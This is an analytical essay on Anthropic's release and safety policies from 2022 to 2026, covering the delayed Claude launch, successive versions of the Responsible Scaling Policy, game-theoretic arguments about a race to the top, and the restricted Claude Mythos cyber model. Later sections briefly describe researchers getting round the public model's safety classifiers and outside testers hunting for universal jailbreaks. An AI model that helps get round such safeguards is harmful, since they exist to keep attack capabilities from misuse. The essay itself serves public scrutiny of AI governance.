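But the signal was weaker than the paper implies. Anthropic hadn't publicly promised in 2022 to hold Claude back, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind. Its rivals could also hardly have read the delay as a signal, because Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, after the race had started. If OpenAI's executives did hear about Claude in the autumn of 2022, they seem to have concluded that a competitor was about to launch.

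How much the decision to hold Claude back reveals about Anthropic's priorities also depends on how much money the company expected to lose by waiting. Almost nobody in the summer of 2022 foresaw what a chatbot would be worth. Suppose Amodei thought there was a 5% chance that Claude would bring in $5 billion and a 95% chance that it would bring in $20 million. The expected cost of waiting was then about $270 million, a large sum for a young company but a small fraction of the billions that Perrigo had in mind. Amodei also expected to release Claude eventually, and he could not have known that three months would matter so much.

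### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some people who spoke to Amodei in Anthropic's early years believed that Claude's delay was part of a wider policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, understood that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, got the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. As Branwen recalled it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones to the public. It would wait for someone else to raise the standard and then catch up, so that it would neither fuel a race nor become irrelevant.

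The first two generations of Claude fitted this description. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. Perrigo described it as the most capable publicly available AI system by some measures, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a commitment without admitting it. Some also thought Amodei had misled people whose money or support he needed.

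Several Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made such a commitment. Some described it as a strategy that Anthropic had more or less followed for a time. One researcher, who joined in 2023, wrote that colleagues had certainly discussed being careful about when to release models, but that these discussions had always been "general thoughts about strategy". A critic responded that another employee had confidently described the understanding as widespread in 2022. After seeing that employee's words privately, the researcher still thought they referred only to the same general discussions.

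Anthropic's public documents mostly support the employees. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier abilities, which is not a promise to stay behind. It also warned there against being so cautious that safety researchers would only work with systems far behind the frontier. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling potential investors about a planned model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. In the pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

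Branwen thought the pitch and the private assurances could both be true. A company that kept its best model in-house could still make newcomers give up, because it could release something better whenever one of them became a threat. Others doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars on the understanding that Anthropic would never sell a better product than its main rival.

Another, narrower defence of Claude 3 is that it may have done little to make OpenAI move faster, since it came out almost a year after GPT-4 and OpenAI probably had better models in development. But this defence changes the rule from not exceeding what rivals have released to not exceeding what they might have in private, which outsiders can't check.

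Based on the public evidence, Anthropic probably did not make a formal promise. But Moskovitz and Branwen separately came away with the same specific understanding, so it is unlikely that they simply misheard. The most plausible explanation is that Amodei described his strategy at the time, his listeners took it as more binding than he intended, and Anthropic changed course without telling them. A strategy does poorly on the constraint test if a company can drop it unannounced, even after following it for two years.

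In the podcast where he looked back on the 2022 decision, Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic tries "not to make too many promises" and to keep the ones it makes (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). He also said that Anthropic aimed to stay on the frontier while working on safety and security.

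## Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 to 2026: did rivals follow?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a detailed set of voluntary promises about managing catastrophic risks from its models. It hoped that other companies would copy the policy, which makes the RSP the best available test of the race to the top. Other companies published similar policies, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its own, arguing that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping while its rivals carried on.

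### How a race to the top should work

The theory has four steps. A company adopts a safeguard that its rivals lack. It gains customers, staff or a better reputation. Its rivals copy the safeguard so that they don't look irresponsible. Finally, governments require all companies to have it, which is politically easier once several already do.

In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said Anthropic worked on it for years before it had any commercial use. The work attracted researchers, and Amodei encouraged recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then built interpretability teams too, and Anthropic had to find a new way to stand out. This account is slightly oversimplified, because some of Anthropic's founders had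 already done such research at Google and OpenAI, but it shows how competition for staff could spread a safety practice.

The phrase "race to the top" goes back at least to September 2023, when Anthropic used it in announcing the RSP. The idea of leading by example is older. In March 2022, a few months before Anthropic decided to hold Claude back, Dario Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* that the company should be "a player in the space that sets a good example" and encourage others to do the same. Daniela Amodei compared AI with financial services, where she had worked under strict regulation. She was amazed that AI had so little regulation and hoped industry bodies would start to set standards.

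Anthropic therefore held the core of the theory before the 2022 decision and can't have learned it from that experience. The company doesn't claim otherwise. The decision would also be an odd source for the theory, since no rival copied Anthropic's restraint. In March 2022 the founders did not yet describe competition as the force that would make others follow. Dario Amodei also said then that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, a limit that later versions of the theory leave out.

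### Adding a reward for restraint

The payoff table from the prisoner's dilemma can show how large the gain from a safeguard has to be. Suppose that customers, recruits and the public together give any company that restrains itself a reward worth *s*:

| | Company B restrains | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A restrains** | 3 + *s*, 3 + *s* | *s*, 5 |
| **Company A releases** | 5, *s* | 1, 1 |

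If B restrains, A does better by restraining too when 3 + *s* is more than 5, so *s* must be above 2. If B releases, A does better by restraining when *s* is above 1. This gives three cases:

- When *s* is above 2, restraint is always best, and both companies hold back.
- When *s* is between 1 and 2, one company restrains while the other releases.
- When *s* is below 1, nothing changes, and both release.

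In the middle case, with *s* at 1.5, a company that restrains alone gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by joining the race. Its rival gets 5 by releasing and would get only 4.5 by also restraining. A company can therefore profit from being careful without giving its rival any reason to follow, so Anthropic's commercial success does not by itself show that a race to the top is under way.

The reward may also shrink as the safeguard spreads. Customers who choose a company because it is safer than its rivals have no reason to prefer it once the others catch up. Suppose the reward is 4 for a company that restrains alone but only 1 for each company when both do. The first company does better by restraining, but its rival would get only the smaller reward for following, so it still does better by releasing, with 5 instead of 4.

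A law can solve this problem, because a fine of *s* on any company that releases has the same thresholds as the reward but doesn't shrink when everyone complies. The theory's last step is therefore essential if the reward depends on standing out.

### What Anthropic promised

The first RSP was built on if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

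Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the protections weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until February 2026, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

The policy changed how Anthropic behaved. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, describes the work this required in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption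 requests and get partner companies to apply the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have managed this without a policy like this one, because busy teams would have had other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky is an insider and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. But his account is specific, and the classifiers were a real burden on the company and its customers. This is the strongest evidence in the policy's favor on the constraint test.

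Anthropic also adjusted the policy when a requirement became difficult to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as technical staff. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it less convincing. Karnofsky later wrote that protecting the weights from sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

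### Who followed, and why

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. They also found that the frameworks had served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

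Anthropic cites this record as a success, and the order of events fits its theory. But Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic led its rivals to adopt them, since the companies were also under the same regulatory pressure.

Governments were asking for such policies throughout this period. In July 2023, two months before the RSP, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025.

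The frameworks came out close to the dates of these summits. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before Seoul, and Meta published its own about a week before Paris. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's, a long delay for a race. A government deadline explains Meta's timing much better than fear of losing customers or staff to Anthropic.

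The idea came partly from outside Anthropic. Karnofsky developed it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they pitched it to companies. If Anthropic had refused, they might have persuaded another company to go first. Still, a government can more easily ask for a safety framework when it can point to a working example, so Anthropic probably influenced the summits as well as the companies. Its example probably made frameworks appear sooner and look more alike, but there is much less reason to think that none would have appeared without it.

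A company can publish a safety framework without doing anything expensive, so it also matters what rivals copied. Karnofsky acknowledged that no law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that other companies' adoption of if-then commitments had been somewhat limited in substance. Copied safeguards are better evidence for a race to the top, and Anthropic says that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. Anthropic doesn't show how many of them would have built these classifiers anyway.

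*Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that competition can push companies to become safer but can't ensure that none of them acts unsafely. For some risks, ensuring that none does matters far more. If one company's model helped someone start an epidemic, the other companies' caution would be little protection.

### Promises that depend on competitors

From the start, Anthropic's policy let it loosen its own restrictions if a rival behaved recklessly. The first RSP allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. In October 2024, version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including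 from its own models, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

Six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI included a clause on rivals' releases in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would confirm that the danger had really changed before adjusting its own requirements. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

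Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's was in one way looser because it could apply before a rival had released anything. This makes it harder to treat OpenAI's clause as evidence against the race to the top. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied Anthropic, and METR had suggested an exception of this kind to companies in 2023. But if Anthropic gets credit for the frameworks that followed its own, it should also get some blame for the exceptions in them.

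These clauses are also risky because a company may be wrong about its rivals. A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot reportedly hurried the launch of ChatGPT, and a similar rumour can trigger a clause that applies when a rival is "about to" pass a threshold.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a comprehensive rewrite of the RSP. It kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped its promise, or apparent promise, to pause whenever it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. It also separated the precautions it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry, which included protecting model weights against theft by governments.

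The new policy also requires two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic published an assessment of its original theory alongside the new policy. The company said the RSP had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, that ASL-3 had proved feasible, and that other companies and lawmakers had adopted similar frameworks.

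Anthropic also described two main failures. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear warning that persuaded other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

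The other failure was political, as governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company therefore could not put in place some of the protections Anthropic expected to need next. Anthropic quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

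Williams and Freund describe how the rewrite changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, the old policy favored caution, while the new one favors continuing.

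An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, the first two of which concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay its own for as long as it needs to make a strong case that it is safe, while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
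| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not commit to delay in the most worrying situation, when a competitor is close behind and careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful it is. The third commitment does contribute to a race to the top, because it obliges Anthropic to learn from others. But it applies only to safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival.

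Anthropic dropped the pause language just as one of its thresholds was becoming difficult to judge. The old policy had required a detailed safety argument once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said it was increasingly hard to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic didn't begin the rewrite to avoid judging that model. It had also voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Still, the change removed a requirement shortly before Anthropic was likely to have to meet it.

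### The argument over the change

Karnofsky defended the rewrite as a correction of design mistakes. He wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers practices they could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He had never seen a voluntary pause as a core purpose. He thought the old policy had started to hinder progress. In his view, people had worked hard to reach the ASL-3 goals because they were difficult but possible, while the next goals were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope for more time.

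His best argument is that the old policy made it harder to write honest reports. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have forced the company to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards stronger, than they might be, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

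That is a serious problem, but Anthropic could have solved it by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, instead of removing the penalty. Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* in 2023 that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Karnofsky replied that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do this, and that Anthropic was already running trials.

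He also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity, not a warning. But the prisoner's dilemma predicts exactly that. His conclusion requires the stronger claim that these companies would keep going even if everyone else agreed to stop. If so, they prefer a race to mutual restraint, and no promise to cooperate will change what they do, though a law or a large enough reward could.

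Karnofsky once expected a race to the top in which companies competed over the wording of their policies. He now expects a few companies to do good work because they employ people who believe in it, and the rest to match the parts that outsiders can see. This view is more realistic, but such a race gives companies a reason to neglect what outsiders can't see, such as the security of a data centre, which is harder to compare than a polished Risk Report.

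Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to break the old policy in practice. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, he argued that the company had broken promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to this. In an earlier exchange, a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it.

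Hubinger has since said, in the comments on Karnofsky's post, that he was only explaining where the policy's lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka replied that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they could change the policy if they didn't. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But Karnofsky accepts that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise, and Thomas said he and other employees had shown poor judgment in how they talked about the policy.

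The dispute matters for the theory because no court enforces a voluntary promise, so only the embarrassment of breaking it ties a company's hands, in CSET's sense. Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of the RSP as dishonourable. Mowshowitz replied that this reaction was the enforcement mechanism. If a company can avoid the embarrassment by explaining that it never meant to bind itself, fewer people will believe its next promise or its rivals' promises.

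Mowshowitz and Habryka objected that Anthropic had gained trust, recruits and protection from criticism by promising to pause, and said it should lose some of that for abandoning the promise. Neither thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would now release models almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever made a long and costly pause.

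Williams and Freund ended up more favorable. At first they disliked the loss of the pause commitment because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that the public can't use. They also warned that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework", and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks.

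They argued that if the main obstacle is that no company can realistically act alone, as Anthropic reasoned, then the solution is regulation, and Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has. Hubinger said that the original theory had depended heavily on turning these policies into law. He now considered that extremely unlikely, and said people should have less confidence in the theory.

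On the outcome test, Anthropic does better than a company that explains away every disappointment, because it predicted that thresholds would produce agreement and acknowledged that they hadn't. But its larger conclusion, that it should stay at the frontier, did not change. It treated rivals' copying of the RSP as a reason to keep leading, and their seeming unwillingness to accept burdensome limits as a reason not to fall behind.

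### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since the rewrite. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. That month Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of the model's hacking abilities, although the new policy has no category for cyberattacks. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

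Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of its changes reduced access to complete Risk Reports. Anthropic must now show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff with normal clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The company said it made the change because it was growing and needed to protect some very sensitive information. This slightly weakens one of the policy's few internal checks, because fewer employees will see the full report and be able to object if the public version leaves out too much.

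Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is for that automation to help double the previous rate of progress, and for the doubling to seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the total gain is 9 times in a normal year and 81 times (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

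In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. That is a cautious reading of the rule, and, as Karnofsky had argued, such a reading is easier to make when it doesn't trigger an automatic pause. But a METR review published the same month found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much research was accelerating. The finding supports the worry about companies assessing their own work and shows why outside reviews are useful.

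Anthropic can keep its promises to match its rivals only if it knows what precautions they take. Companies might also need to agree on how long to delay a model, but American antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky. In 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. Altman, whose company also called for shared standards that year, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, the Associated Press reported in September. The same report described a lawsuit in which chatbot subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down AI. Their evidence was that the companies' leaders had publicly supported a slowdown.

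Amodei's request goes beyond the original theory. In a race to the top, companies don't need permission to cooperate, because each one copies the leader for its own benefit. A company needs an agreement when copying the leader would hurt it more than help it, as in the two lower cases of the payoff table. A binding agreement would let the companies choose between both restraining and both releasing, so neither would have to fear restraining alone.

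But the same agreement could also protect the leading companies from competition, by letting them jointly delay expensive new models while still selling the old ones. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in November 2026. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

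## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

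According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restraint. The company had judged the model's catastrophic risks under that policy to be low. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, though no rule required it to continue.

### The reasons and the evidence

Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the post that launched the defensive programme of that name. The same skill helps people repair software and attack it, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block attackers. It also expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before then.

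Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

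These were Anthropic's own results, but outsiders could check some of them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He expected that the caution was warranted this time, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

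*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defences, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company.

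Other models were also changing this work. Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written reports of security flaws had gone from obviously wrong to good within about a month. Few people had access to Mythos Preview then, so other models probably wrote most of those reports.

### Partners and conditions

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

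On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic said it would release models of this strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable model. But it did not say how well they would have to work, just as OpenAI had set no threshold for releasing the full GPT-2.

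### Three weeks later

By 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, anyone could use a comparable model. AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks, so Anthropic may have kept a small lead.

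OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because training a frontier model takes much longer than three weeks. AISI attributes hacking skills largely to general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, any developer that keeps improving its general models will end up with one that is good at hacking, whether it wants one or not. Anthropic could decide who used its own model, but it had little influence over when another model with similar abilities appeared.

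OpenAI's Sam Altman attacked the decision on a podcast, calling it "clearly incredible marketing" and comparing Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic was actually giving away the $100 million in credits, though free credits are also a common way to win customers who will pay later.

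OpenAI's written policy was more moderate. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published that April, argued that limiting such models to very few partners was a mistake because attackers would not wait. It also rejected unrestricted release. OpenAI's existing Trusted Access programme offered several tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or more permissive models. OpenAI also wanted to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through the security companies that already served them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed that defenders should get the strongest tools before the public, but disagreed about how many defenders should get them and how soon.

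The security researcher Bruce Schneier went further than Altman. In an April interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said that many smaller models were just as capable. In May, his *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited AISI's result and an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more help from its user. He was largely right by May, but AISI's April tests had shown a clear gap between Mythos Preview and every earlier model AISI had tried, so the lead Anthropic had described was real, though short.

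### A public version in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry that might be dangerous, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says this affects under 5% of sessions and that the classifiers will block some harmless requests.

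This arrangement withholds an ability and releases the rest of the model, which is possible only with hosted access. It depends on the classifiers resisting jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and did not find one. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

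Anthropic's account of its safeguards changed within three weeks. On 22 May it said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said Anthropic had "yet to develop" them. A week later Anthropic called them robust enough for general release. It can't have built them in that week, because it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch and outsiders had been testing them for weeks. The 2 June statement may have been out of date. But Anthropic had never published a standard for the safeguards to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had become more willing to accept their faults.

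### The government steps in

On 2 June, before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Lawfare reported that critics of the draft had feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing. The final version gave the government less than the 90 days of early access first proposed.

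On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export control laws to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

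The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it named the eight models it had used. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

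On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners, and that officials would approve access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

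Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary. The think tank often criticises Trump, but it accepts that acting against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects that Congress had not authorised the system and that the public could not see its rules.

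These events make later acts of restraint harder to interpret, because under the constraint test, restraint counts only if the company was free to abandon it. Anthropic's decision in April meets that condition, but OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 does not, because Altman said openly that the company had planned to give everyone access at once.

### Did the delay help defenders?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and some partners had it for several weeks before the announcement. Even counting from February, defenders had only about two months before a comparable model was generally available.

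They found far more flaws in that time than they could fix. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The report is most detailed about open-source software, where Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
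|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported at maintainers' request before anyone had checked them.)

If the unchecked flaws were as likely to be serious as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It may also have missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

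Companies that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Customers of Claude Security, a product that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic did not say how serious those flaws were, but the figure supports OpenAI's argument for broad access, because a somewhat weaker model may do more good if it reaches the people who can change the code.

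In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but this means outsiders have to rely on its counts.

Finding flaws quickly and fixing them slowly is also dangerous. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can learn where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test, Mythos needed 31 minutes to produce an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that takes a month to install updates may be less safe during that month than if nobody had found the flaw.

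GPT-5.5 provides some evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited, and is the nearest thing to a control group in any of the cases so far. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pointed out that its public launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. This suggests that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in April, with safeguards like OpenAI's, without causing a disaster. The comparison is imperfect, because the two models' safeguards may have differed, and partners had fixed some important flaws before GPT-5.5 came out. Serious attacks can also take months to prepare or discover.

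Project Glasswing also addressed only part of the problem. Its partners were looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, but criminals who can get in through a known flaw don't need a new one. They don't need the best models either. As OpenAI argued in April, weaker models can already help them do real harm, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not stop attacks that used weaker models.

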